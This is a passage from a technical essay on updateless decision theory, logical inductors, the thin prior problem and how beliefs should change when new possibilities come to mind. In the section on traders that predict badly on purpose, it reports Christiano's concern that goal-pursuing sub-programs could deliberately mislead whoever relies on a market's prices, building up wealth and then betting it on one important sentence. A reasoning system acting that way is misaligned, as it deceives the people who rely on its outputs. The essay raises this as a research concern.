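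The alternative is to keep Dai's rule and restrict the prior. Demski leaves open whether a prior can be rich enough for an agent to learn about many decision problems, including counterfactual muggings, and still satisfy Learning-UDT. Such a prior would have to limit how much one possible world can depend on what the agent does in another. Researchers who study learning often make a similar assumption, that the environment contains no irreversible traps, because an agent that might fall into one can't safely explore. But Demski concedes that nothing in reality forbids an Omega who keeps coming back. Excluding one from the prior would mean assuming a fact in order to prove a theorem. Demski suspects that an agent with limited computing power might have some restriction of this kind automatically, since it can only represent finitely many dependencies between worlds at a time.

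### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski also suggests dividing the prior into hypotheses and treating them like parties to a negotiation. In John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get with no agreement.

Suppose Omega will come to the agent five times about the same coin, and the agent has $500 and, without an agreement, would end up with nothing in both branches.

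| Times the agent pays | Money if heads | Money if tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 25,250 | 0 |

The average is highest if the agent pays all five times, and the product is highest if it pays twice. Paying twice maximises expected value only under a prior that gives heads a probability of 1/101, the threshold found earlier, where every row has the same expected value. So the bargain in effect replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads about 1% of the time.

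*Geometric UDT* turns this into a general rule. Without an agreement, each hypothesis gets what it would get from an agent that updates, and the rule maximises the product of the gains over that baseline. Demski distinguishes the honest prior, which describes what the agent believes, from the fair prior that the bargain produces. In the nosy version of puppies and rainbows, an updating agent makes whichever people value. No policy is better for both hypotheses, so an agent following the bargain does the same.

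A commenter on *Geometric UDT* objects that making rainbows everywhere was the right answer. If the designers want their values satisfied in every possible world, which world they are in doesn't matter, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds describe what the designers want. But if the odds express uncertainty about what the designers truly value, making only rainbows could be an avoidable catastrophe, and Demski claims that the bargain is better by their true values, whatever those are. The figures don't support so strong a claim. If people value rainbows, the bargain gives them 100, while the rainbow policy would have given them 200. If they value puppies, the bargain gives them 90 instead of nothing. The bargain is therefore a kind of insurance, which lowers expected value by 5 under the honest prior.

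The rule also fails when two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders. Any policy that gains under one then loses under the other, so the product of the gains can't rise above zero, and the rule can't distinguish a policy that gains under every other hypothesis from one that gains under none. Demski expects such pairs to be common in sets of hypotheses that come from machine learning.

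### Would a good prior contain such worlds?

Dai is not convinced that learning is the problem. The woman who never eats apples because she expects a reward after death updates correctly and still acts on a strange belief, so Dai asks why Lizard World should count against UDT in particular. A reasonable prior would presumably give both ideas a low probability. Dai thinks it is up to philosophy to work out what such a prior contains and whether there are objective standards for it.

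Demski replies that an updating agent has ways to correct a belief about heaven that don't work on Lizard World. Evidence can lower the probability of heaven, if the hypothesis makes any predictions about life on Earth. Designers can also give the agent feedback about which actions are valuable. Neither evidence nor feedback changes the weights that an updateless agent uses. A preference for simple hypotheses does affect those weights, but may not help much. "Earth, plus a reward for avoiding apples" takes longer to describe than Earth alone, so it gets less weight. But the lizards might reward certain behaviour in many different worlds, in which case a program for their world wouldn't need to mention Earth.

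Dai's position is still hard to refute, because a prior that gave such worlds little enough weight would solve the problem. But nobody has said how to write one down. An updating agent only needs a prior good enough for evidence to correct, while an updateless agent needs one that is already right about everything that could affect its policy.

Another view is that the odd worlds cancel out. For every world that rewards refusing Omega, there may be another that punishes it, and the agent can ignore both if they have equal weight. This is plausible if nobody has reason to expect more of one kind than the other. But under the universal prior, a program one bit longer has half the weight. If the lizards' opponents need one extra bit, half of the lizards' influence remains, so they only have to double the reward they offer. Demski accepts that the original claim was too strong and now claims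 only that a broad prior not designed with this problem in mind will probably lead to many decisions that depend more on alternative worlds than on what the agent knows about its own.

### Commitment and the use of information

When other agents can predict an agent's policy, they can exploit how it responds to information. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that an agent must therefore trade off responding well to surprises against being hard to exploit. Committing early makes it harder to exploit, but leaves it unable to respond if the commitment turns out to be a mistake.

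Soto illustrates this with the game of Chicken, where each player can insist on getting its way or yield. Suppose a player gets 3 for insisting while the other yields, 1 for yielding while the other insists, 2 if both yield, and −10 if both insist. A committed player insists whatever happens. A responsive player yields to a committed one, and two responsive players both yield. If a player's prior gives probability p to the other being responsive, committing is worth 3p − 10(1 − p) and staying responsive is worth 2p + (1 − p). Committing is therefore better when p is above 11/12.

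Two updateless players who both start with p = 0.95 will both commit, and each gets −10. Seeing the other's commitment in time wouldn't help, because a committed player's policy is to insist anyway. If both had started at 0.9, they would have stayed responsive and got 2 each.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied to Soto that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn or fearing information. An updateless agent responds to news as its past self would have wanted, which often means making full use of it, as with Dai's urn. On this view, the agent should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent deliberately punishes it for knowing something, and the punishing agent should lose by doing so.

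Soto accepts this description and says that the trade-off remains. An updateless agent can choose a policy that responds to information, but its prior determines whether it does. No rule for making this choice works for every set of beliefs an agent might have, and Soto has seen no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would arrive at priors that let them coordinate. Another commenter argues that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updating one, since "update as usual" is one of the policies it can choose. Soto answers that this is true only when judged by the agent's own prior, and that any prior for a complicated world leaves out a great deal.

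Yudkowsky's reply corrects a common misunderstanding of the theory, but Soto seems right about the remaining problem. Both players in the example respond to information exactly as their past selves wanted. They do badly because each past self was wrong about the other player. The lizards exploited the same mistake, being wrong about a fact the agent had not learned.

### The prior as a measure of caring

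All of this treats the weights as beliefs, which can be right or wrong. Dai's original essay instead introduces them as part of the agent's preferences about how the various worlds should unfold. On this reading, P(w) measures how much the agent cares about what happens in w. The formula doesn't distinguish the two readings, because it contains only the product of weight and utility. Doubling the weight of a world and halving every utility in it leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. People also usually expect beliefs to change with evidence, but updateless agents never revise their weights.

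If this is right, an agent that leaves its umbrella at home for the sake of the lizards has made no factual mistake. It cares about Lizard World, and living on Earth is no more a reason to stop than moving abroad is a reason to stop caring about one's family. Its prior then expresses a value rather than a factual assumption, so the agent needs no evidence for it. The 1/2 in Nesov's problem means that the agent cares equally about the two ways the coin could have landed. Two people could agree on every fact about the coin and still disagree about whether to pay, without either being mistaken.

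This view avoids the demand for a correct prior, but it is hard to believe in the case of the coin. Most people who think they should pay Omega think so because the coin was fair, and they would change their minds if it turned out to have tails on both sides. Demski argues that theorists who apply UDT assume that the prior correctly describes the situation. They therefore need to judge a prior by more than how accurately it predicts the single outcome that occurred. Demski suggests a standard close to frequentism, under which a toss is fair if one can naturally see it as part of a series in which heads comes up about half the time, with no pattern that one is clever enough to exploit.

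The caring view also doesn't help designers choose the weights. They would have to decide how much a machine should care about each possible world, and most people have no settled opinion about that. The view is even harder to accept if Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi instead of a coin, since the agent would then be paying to benefit a world that could not have existed.

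## Logical inductors and the thin prior problem

An updateless agent needs a prior that leaves a digit of pi uncertain if it is to pay Omega over that digit. AIXI and the agents with reflective oracles lack such a prior, and ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one either. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A sentence must be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it, so the agent has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

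*Inductive Coherence* (2016) cites Haim Gaifman's 1964 result that, given some axioms, a coherent distribution over sentences is always a weighted mixture of the complete and consistent ways to label every sentence true or false. A theorem is true under all of these labellings, so it has probability one even before anyone proves it. Only sentences that the axioms leave undecided can have a probability strictly between zero and one.

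Gödel's theorem rules out a computable prior of this kind for arithmetic. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this also removes the grain of truth, because if every hypothesis the agent can compute conflicts with some consequence of the theory, its prior contains no correct hypothesis.

### Demski's random theories

One could try to build a prior over mathematics by numbering all sentences and applying the universal prior to their truth values as a sequence of bits. Demski explains in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) that this fails because the universal prior contains no information that the bits represent sentences. A sentence A and its negation have different numbers, so an agent that accepted A would still give some probability to its negation.

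Demski instead builds whole theories at random. A simple grammar produces sentences one random symbol at a time, so short sentences come up more often. The process adds each new sentence to a list unless it contradicts the sentences already there, and continues forever. The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that it ever appears on the list.

This prior is coherent. A provable sentence can never contradict the list, so it joins when it eventually comes up, and it therefore has probability one. If A is on the list and A implies B, the negation of B can never join, so B eventually joins.

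No computer can run the process exactly, because no general procedure determines whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski approximates it with a program that searches for a contradiction for a limited time t after adding each sentence, and removes the sentence if it finds one. The program counts how often A appears before its negation, then starts a new list with a larger t. The share of lists containing A converges to A's prior probability. At any finite t, the program treats a theorem with a very long proof as an open question, which is the kind of uncertainty an embedded agent needs.

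The prior also contains an odd assumption, which Christiano noticed at a MIRI workshop. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, illustrates it with 10¹⁰⁰ numbered sentences that no axiom connects. If the agent learns that exactly 90% of them are true, it should give each a probability of about 0.9. But Demski's process adds the sentences one at a time, and each is as likely to be negated as not. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ additions, 10% of all the sentences are false, so the rest must be true. The seventh sentence has a short description, so it tends to be added early and gets a probability of about 1/2. In effect, the prior treats simple cases as likely exceptions to any general trend, although the agent has no evidence for this.

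### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues start from a condition on how an agent's probabilities change over time, rather than from a particular prior. They imagine a market that sells shares in sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for a sentence is the price at which the agent will buy or sell a share in it, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 1/2.

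Each day the agent also receives some theorems from a slow and reliable source, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process. For example, on day n the process could supply every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The agent's task is to assign good prices to sentences long before the proofs arrive.

A trader is a program that places orders each day after seeing the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only efficient traders, whose running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Each day, they value a trader's holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that elementary logic and the theorems proved so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed number under any of these labellings, but can grow without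 limit.

Suppose the market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the equation is proved on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, every share it holds is certain to be worth $1, so it makes 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms imply that φ or ψ is true but don't settle which. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" arrives, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling.

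A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, meaning that no such trader can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one. The agent may still lose some money to people who know theorems that it doesn't. This standard is weaker than the coherence that subjectivists require, which no embedded agent can achieve. A computer can meet the weaker standard, though only over an infinite run of days.

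### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does the following on day n:

1. It takes the first n traders from a fixed list that includes every efficient trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget under any remaining labelling.
3. It combines all the orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
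4. It searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most $2⁻ⁿ, whatever turns out to be true.

A fixed-point argument like the one for reflective oracles proves that such prices exist. It uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined order would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. This rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined order only buys shares that cost $1 and only sells shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm tries prices one after another until it finds some that are close enough.

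The argument requires traders' orders to vary continuously with prices. Consider the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today". If a trader bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more, the market could not settle at any price. If the trader's orders change continuously, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does not trade.

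The combined trader's gains add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and that copy's gains would eventually outweigh the losses of all the others, which come to at most $2 after weighting. The combined trader would then exploit the market, which contradicts the bound on its gains. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

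The weights work much like a prior over hypotheses. Suppose only two traders place orders for a sentence. At price p, the first on the list buys 0.9 − p shares and the second buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. The first has twice the weight of the second, so the orders cancel when 2 × (0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 0, which gives a price of 0.7. If the traders swapped places on the list, the price would be 0.5. When a trader keeps losing, its copies with small budgets exhaust them first. The copies with larger budgets have less weight, so the trader's influence shrinks, just as a failing hypothesis loses probability.

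### What the guarantees cover

Most of the guarantees have the same kind of proof. If a logical inductor's prices failed to follow some pattern, a trader could make money from the failure, so the prices must eventually follow it. For example, if a price kept moving below 0.4 and back above 0.6 forever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time and gain without limit, so every price must converge. By similar arguments, the limiting prices are coherent, and the probability of every theorem converges to one.

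Logical induction's main advantage over Demski's approximation, which also converges to coherent probabilities, is how early it recognises patterns. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on successive inputs, and the axioms don't imply that every output is 0, 1 or 2. You can still prove the claim for any particular input by running the program. A logical inductor learns to give the nth of these claims a probability near one by day n, however long the proof would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

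A logical inductor learns frequencies where it can't identify a pattern. If no efficient method predicts certain distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays near there until somebody has time to calculate the digit. The prices of all ten possibilities also come to total about $1. If 90% of the sentences in a sequence are true and the false ones look randomly scattered, the inductor learns to price the next sentence at about 90 cents. It therefore avoids the mistake in Hahn's example, but it does so by learning from how earlier sentences turned out, not by conditioning on a statement about the total.

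A logical inductor also forms sensible beliefs about itself. The probability it gives a sentence eventually matches the probability it expects to give that sentence later, so it doesn't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. If each sentence in a series is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 80 cents, the prices on those days approach 80 cents.

If the axioms don't settle a sentence, its final price is strictly between 0 and 1, and differs from each by at least a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. This bound resembles the universal prior's preference for short programs, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final prices also dominate the universal prior. A logical inductor can therefore learn from ordinary observations too, if the agent represents them as sentences that the axioms don't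 settle.

However, all these guarantees describe what happens eventually. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, because it uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. An embedded agent has to act on a particular day, and the guarantees give little assurance that its prices will be good by then.

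Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no method a computer can approximate can do all three of the following: avoid unwarranted certainty, meet even a weak standard of coherence, and become sure of a general law as it sees more instances of it. Logical inductors lack the third property. For example, an inductor that uses Peano arithmetic never becomes sure that the axioms are consistent, even though it learns to expect no contradiction in proofs of any length it can compute.

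### What a logical inductor assumes

A logical inductor starts with axioms, but an agent can treat them as evidence instead. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on new axioms gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, so an agent could start with pure logic and condition on Peano arithmetic. In the sense defined at the beginning, the axioms are an assumption relative to the inductor for pure logic, and they are explicit.

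The order and budgets of the traders are harder to inspect. Two inductors with the same axioms but different lists of traders eventually agree on everything the axioms settle, but they can differ widely before then. The criterion doesn't require them to agree on what the axioms leave open. The list therefore has the same role as Solomonoff's reference machine, and an unlucky choice can trap an agent in a similar way.

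*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and makes two conditional bets, first that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and second that it will get nothing if it takes the $10. The prices reflect these bets, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet is then accurate, and the second is void because its condition is false. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets forever, much as the dogmatic prior kept AIXI at the left-hand lever.

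Making the agent occasionally act at random works here, because the trader loses money whenever the agent takes the $10. But exploration poses the same dangers as it did for AIXI, and the results may also mislead the agent if people respond differently to random acts than to deliberate ones.

### The thin prior problem

An agent that acts on the latest prices of a logical inductor favours paying Omega until it calculates that the digit of pi means tails, and then refuses. Its earlier self can foresee the refusal and would rewrite its later self to pay if it could.

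In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen explains this wish as a conflict of goals. Before the agent calculates the digit, it cares about both the worlds where the digit is even and the worlds where it is odd, and weighs gains in one against losses in the other. Afterwards, it no longer cares about the worlds with the wrong digit. The earlier and later selves in effect have different utility functions, so the earlier one has reason to interfere with the later one.

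Benson-Tilsen says it isn't obviously possible to avoid the conflict by separating the agent's values from its beliefs, so that it keeps a fixed goal of helping only the real world and only its beliefs change. The agent's observations always fit more than one world, so it has to weigh those worlds against each other, and the weights change as it learns, whether we call them beliefs or values.

For an ordinary coin, an updateless agent avoids the problem by choosing its policy with a fixed prior. It can't do the same so easily with logic. A prior over coins stays the same when the agent calculates it more precisely, but a computable prior over mathematics improves by absorbing theorems. The more refined version has therefore already learned some of the facts that the agent was supposed to leave open. A crude version leaves them open but may not distinguish good policies from bad ones. Benson-Tilsen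 wants a thin prior, which an agent could keep refining without this side effect. He asks for four properties:

1. **Updateless.** Thinking longer must not add logical facts to the prior. The prior has absorbed a fact once it starts giving less weight to worlds because they violate it. It may contain some facts from the beginning, because the agent never has to learn those. One could also settle for a prior that is updateless enough to leave the agent with no reason to rewrite itself.
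2. **Knows the consequences of policies.** The prior must contain enough information to show what would happen under each policy the agent could adopt.
3. **Can learn from computations.** The agent must be able to use the results of any amount of later calculation, at least indirectly. For example, it could choose a policy that depends on those results.
4. **Thin, not small.** A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent works out once. It uses them to decide what to calculate next, uses the results to decide what to calculate after that, and so on.

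An agent with a small prior probably has no reason to rewrite itself, but only because its initial beliefs control everything that follows. We could say only that it does whatever seemed best at the start. Benson-Tilsen hopes that a thin prior would let designers predict more than that. He would accept a small prior if it contained enough for the agent to learn from later calculations and if people understood it well enough.

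The first two properties are hard to combine because working out what a policy leads to is itself a mathematical problem. Benson-Tilsen compares the task to finding a maximum entropy prior for logic, one that contains the results the agent already has and no others.

He suggests two mathematical forms for the answer. The simpler is a single probability distribution over complete lists of truth values. The agent would need to condition this distribution on a finite record of its finished calculations in a reasonable time.

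The other is a function that takes any such record, real or imagined, and returns a distribution over what else would be true if the calculations had come out that way. The two forms are equivalent if the returned distributions fit together as conditional probabilities do, but the second form is more general because it doesn't require this. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, conditioning on "my program outputs defect" makes it likely that the twin defects too. A causal decision theorist could use the second form to suppose that the agent defects without changing the forecast for the twin. Benson-Tilsen also considers letting the function take the agent's actions as inputs.

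### A digit that the traders have absorbed

A logical inductor might seem to provide a thin prior if the agent could go back to what it believed before it learned the digit. A Bayesian can do this. The walker who heard that the bridge stands can still work out what she would have believed if the farmer had said it was gone, because her original prior covered both reports.

Researchers hoped to get something similar from universal inductors, which use the same kind of market but predict a sequence of bits without any built-in reference to logic. Benson-Tilsen explains why this doesn't work. Suppose an early stage of a universal inductor receives just enough results to define pi and pick out a very distant binary digit. It assigns a probability of about 1/2 to the digit being 1, because no trader has had time to calculate it. A much later stage, conditioned on exactly the same results, assigns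 a probability close to 0 or 1, because traders have since calculated the digit and changed the prices by betting on the answer.

If the digit is 0, we can't get sensible beliefs about the case where it is 1 by conditioning the later stage's prices on that, because we would be dividing by a price close to zero. Even for true sentences, the early prices can be too inconsistent for the division to make sense. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a case where "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ alone costs 1 cent, which would give φ a conditional probability of 1,200%, so they cap the result at one. Their theorem about adding axioms doesn't help either, because adding a false statement about a digit of pi makes the axioms inconsistent.

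*Two Major Obstacles* gives an example of how this hurts an agent. An agent learns a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then takes $5 or $10. When b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, if a powerful predictor that doesn't know b expects the agent to take the $5 when b is 0.

| Policy | Money if b = 0 | Money if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
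| Always take the $5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the $5 only if b = 0 | 5 | 110 | 57.50 |

An agent that acts on its latest beliefs always takes the $10, because if b is 0, the reward isn't available, and if b is 1, the agent can no longer control what it would have done if b were 0. People face the same choice when they decline to answer a harmless question so that their silence won't give them away when they do have a secret. An updateless Bayesian would go back to its prior over b and choose the best policy in the table, but a logical inductor has no such prior.

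### Choosing the policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposes a partial remedy. On day n, the agent uses the prices from an earlier stage f(n), such as log n, to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the prices of day n and outputs an action. The early prices determine how the agent uses what it learned later.

With f(n) = log₂ n, an agent on day 1,000,000 chooses its policy using the prices of day 20. Suppose Omega's digit takes until day 1,000 to calculate. On day 20 the market still gives tails a probability of about 1/2, so the agent chooses to pay Omega and still pays after the digit comes out as tails. If the digit could be calculated by day 10, the agent would refuse.

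Demski lets the traders run for exponential time so that the early market can price sentences about day n, where n is only about log n digits long. The agent also occasionally tries policies at random, so it eventually learns to take the $10 instead of the $5.

The method also helps when the agent is more powerful than its predictor. Suppose there is a small sum beside a box, and a weak predictor puts a large sum in the box only if it expects the agent not to take the small one. An agent that can simulate the predictor knows whether the box is full, so it always takes the small sum as well, and the predictor learns to leave the box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy at a stage early enough for the predictor to simulate, it does better by leaving the small sum, because the predictor will respond to that choice.

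Demski calls this a "dirty trick" that gives little insight. The function f has to grow fast enough for the early beliefs to make sense, but slowly enough that they don't include the fact in question, and the method gives no guidance on how to choose f. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent can't use the prices of day 100 until day 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The agent also can't reconsider its policy once it has chosen one. In this respect the early stage resembles Benson-Tilsen's small prior more than a thin one.

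Demski also thinks the method fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it only as a random experiment. If the agent could prove that crossing is bad, it would cross only as an experiment, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would be bad. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if this claim is provable, it is true" also proves the claim. The agent therefore concludes that crossing is bad and never crosses deliberately, although doing so would have been safe. A slower f only delays this conclusion. One commenter doubts the argument and asks what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth bet on crossing. Demski expects the proof to bankrupt the trader but agrees that someone should check.

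Another commenter suggests adding stages, so that a very early market chooses how a later one will choose the policy. Someone replies that this can't remove the trade-off between using a market so early that it hasn't learned enough and one so late that it has learned too much. The agent could know exactly which facts to learn only if it had already thought about all of them or had started with the right prior by luck. They conclude that one should study particular priors, such as the human one, instead of looking for a function f that works in general.

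This seems right about f, since no fixed number of days can separate the useful facts from those the agent should leave open. It doesn't rule out a thin prior, which would sort facts by subject rather than by how long they take to calculate. It is also worse for f to grow too slowly, which could let worlds like the lizards' control the agent's choices, than too fast, which makes the agent miss some opportunities to cooperate.

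### Traders that predict badly on purpose

In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's post, Christiano suggests that the hidden learning of traders matters even for an agent that only makes predictions. Some traders may be programs that pursue goals of their own, and they could predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. His argument that the universal prior is malign rests on the same idea. He concludes that we shouldn't trust a logical inductor's judgments at any finite time, even after it has learned every logical fact we know.

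The no-exploitation criterion offers only partial protection. A trader that makes bad bets loses money, which limits the total harm it can do. But a trader could build up wealth with accurate bets and then bet it all on one important sentence, and the market would still meet the criterion. Christiano would therefore rather study how to make the traders' reasoning visible than how to build an updateless agent.

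Benson-Tilsen agrees that the question about prediction is probably more widely useful, but he doubts that the original problem is purely mathematical. A thin prior has to describe what would follow if a calculation had a different result, and there may be no fact of the matter about that. For example, two people could disagree about whether a different digit of pi would change the circumference of a circle or only the output of one program, without either making an arithmetic error. If there is no fact of the matter, a good thin prior would depend partly on human judgment, as utilities do. One commenter still expects the problem to have a solution if we ask only for a prior that isn't actively bad. That would fit Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that a prior need only be updateless enough to leave the agent with no reason to rewrite itself.

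## Agents that revise their prior when they think of new possibilities

All the agents described so far start with every possibility they will ever consider, or with a fixed procedure for listing them. An embedded agent is too small to do either. It will eventually think of a possibility to which it had not assigned any probability. Economists and philosophers call this awareness growth.

Conditionalising can't add a new possibility, because it only rescales the probabilities of those already on the agent's list. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, point out that a standard Bayesian gives any hypothesis formulated later probability zero forever. If the walker listed only "the bridge stands" and "the bridge is gone", no number of farmers' reports will give "damaged but passable" any probability.

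Not having thought of an event differs from giving it probability zero. Schipper (2025) notes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event probability zero is certain it won't happen, and should be willing to bet everything she owns against it. Someone who has never thought of the event has no view either way. A rule for filling in missing probabilities therefore needn't let an agent change a zero she has already assigned.

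### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. When an agent thinks of a new possibility and learns nothing else, it must keep the ratios between its old probabilities. Suppose the walker gives 0.6 to the bridge standing and 0.4 to it being gone, and then realises that it may be damaged but passable. If she gives this third state 0.2, the other two must share the remaining 0.8 in the same three-to-two ratio as before, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the bridge standing and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to it being gone.

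The rule is conditionalising in reverse. If the walker later learned that the bridge was not damaged, she would divide 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 and return to 0.6 and 0.4. Her first prior is therefore the second one updated on a report she never received. In the sense defined at the beginning, the first prior assumed that the bridge was not damaged, and the second drops that assumption.

The rule doesn't determine the 0.2, since the walker could have chosen 0.01 or 0.99 and kept the same ratio. The number could come from a reserve of probability that the agent sets aside in advance for whatever it hasn't thought of, which Abner Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis. In one of Schipper's examples, someone drawing balls from an urn gives 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to a colour she hasn't seen yet. When a green ball turns up, she splits that last quarter, giving 1/16 to green and 3/16 to the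 colours still unseen. The reserve limits how much green can get, but she had to choose both its size and the split.

A reserve also makes it difficult to update on evidence. To conditionalise on the farmer's report, the walker needs the probability that he would give it if the truth were something she hasn't thought of. If she leaves this probability as an unspecified symbol, the symbol appears in every probability she calculates, and Sterkenburg and de Heide find its meaning unclear.

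Even the requirement to keep the ratios between existing probabilities is doubtful. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, recounts a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A guest in Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. She gives probability 1/2 to the singer being the landlord and 1/2 to it being Bob, who is a tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 1/2. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. Keeping the ratios would require "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" to stay equally probable, which would give the other tenant a probability of zero.

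Applying the rule only to the most detailed, mutually exclusive possibilities avoids this result, because "a tenant" is not one of them. Pettigrew has a different example against that version, in which someone gives 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, then discovers that there are two kinds of liberal. She might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, which makes "liberal" twice as probable as "conservative". This example relies on the principle of indifference, so it is less convincing to anyone who took the cube factory problem seriously. But it does show that nobody can both apply that principle to every new list of possibilities and keep the old ratios.

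Schipper asks why an agent should trust its old probability ratios once it finds that its list of possibilities was incomplete. He imagines an agent with two candidate priors, one that gives a proposition p probability 1/2 and one that gives it 2/3. The agent is 90% confident in the first and acts on whichever candidate has more weight. It then thinks of a second proposition, q, and has to extend both priors to cover the four combinations of p and q. Reverse Bayesianism allows many extensions, so suppose the agent considers ten of the first prior and one of the second. If the first prior's weight is split evenly, each of its extensions gets 0.09, while the second prior's single extension gets 0.1. The agent therefore switches to the prior it had thought unlikely.

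The figures Schipper prints for that single extension do not preserve the ratio they should, but other figures from the same note (1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6) do, and they lead to the same switch. The result depends more on the agent acting on the prior with the most weight. If it averaged over all eleven priors, its probability for p would stay at about 0.52. Schipper suggests that his procedure may suit ideas that transform someone's whole outlook, where dismissing the old prior could be reasonable.

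### Why the usual arguments don't settle the matter

Pettigrew asks what the standard arguments for conditionalising imply about awareness growth. They all support the same rule for updating on evidence, but they have different implications when an agent thinks of new possibilities.

Peter Brown argues that planning to conditionalise has at least as high an expected utility as any other plan. The agent can calculate this only if each world on its list determines what evidence the agent would receive there. The list doesn't determine what new possibilities the agent will think of, and the agent can't plan for a new possibility without already having thought of it. So no plan for awareness growth has an expected utility, and the argument doesn't restrict the agent's new probabilities.

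Someone else could do the calculation for the agent, using a prior that includes the new possibility and matches the agent's on everything old. The agent would then have to keep all its old probabilities exactly, which is the opposite extreme. Since the walker's 0.6 and 0.4 already add up to one, the damaged bridge would get probability zero. Pettigrew objects that this begs the question, because it uses only priors that agree with the old one to evaluate the new one.

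An argument that goes back to David Lewis supports an intermediate condition, that the agent's current probability must be a weighted average of the probabilities it might have later. Otherwise, someone could offer it bets that together guarantee a loss. The same condition caused trouble for maximum entropy, but here it rules out almost nothing. The walker's probability may drop from 0.6 to 0.1 when she thinks of damage, provided some other thought would have raised it to 0.9, because 3/8 × 0.1 + 5/8 × 0.9 = 0.6. Nobody can list her possible thoughts beforehand, so one can always suppose there was such a thought. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to evidence.

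Followers of Jaynes can avoid the question, since they apply maximum entropy to the new list of possibilities and ignore the old probabilities. But then the new probabilities depend on how many states the agent happens to distinguish, as they did for the walker's bridge.

### New hypotheses that fit the past too well

A badly chosen 0.2 would matter less if evidence corrected it. In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an open-minded Bayesian, an agent that adopts new statistical hypotheses as people suggest them. Sterkenburg and de Heide examine whether this agent's predictions converge on the truth once somebody has suggested the true hypothesis. The predictions do converge if only finitely many suggestions follow, but can fail to if the suggestions never stop. In the finite case, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian after the last suggestion, and the true hypothesis is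 among those it considers.

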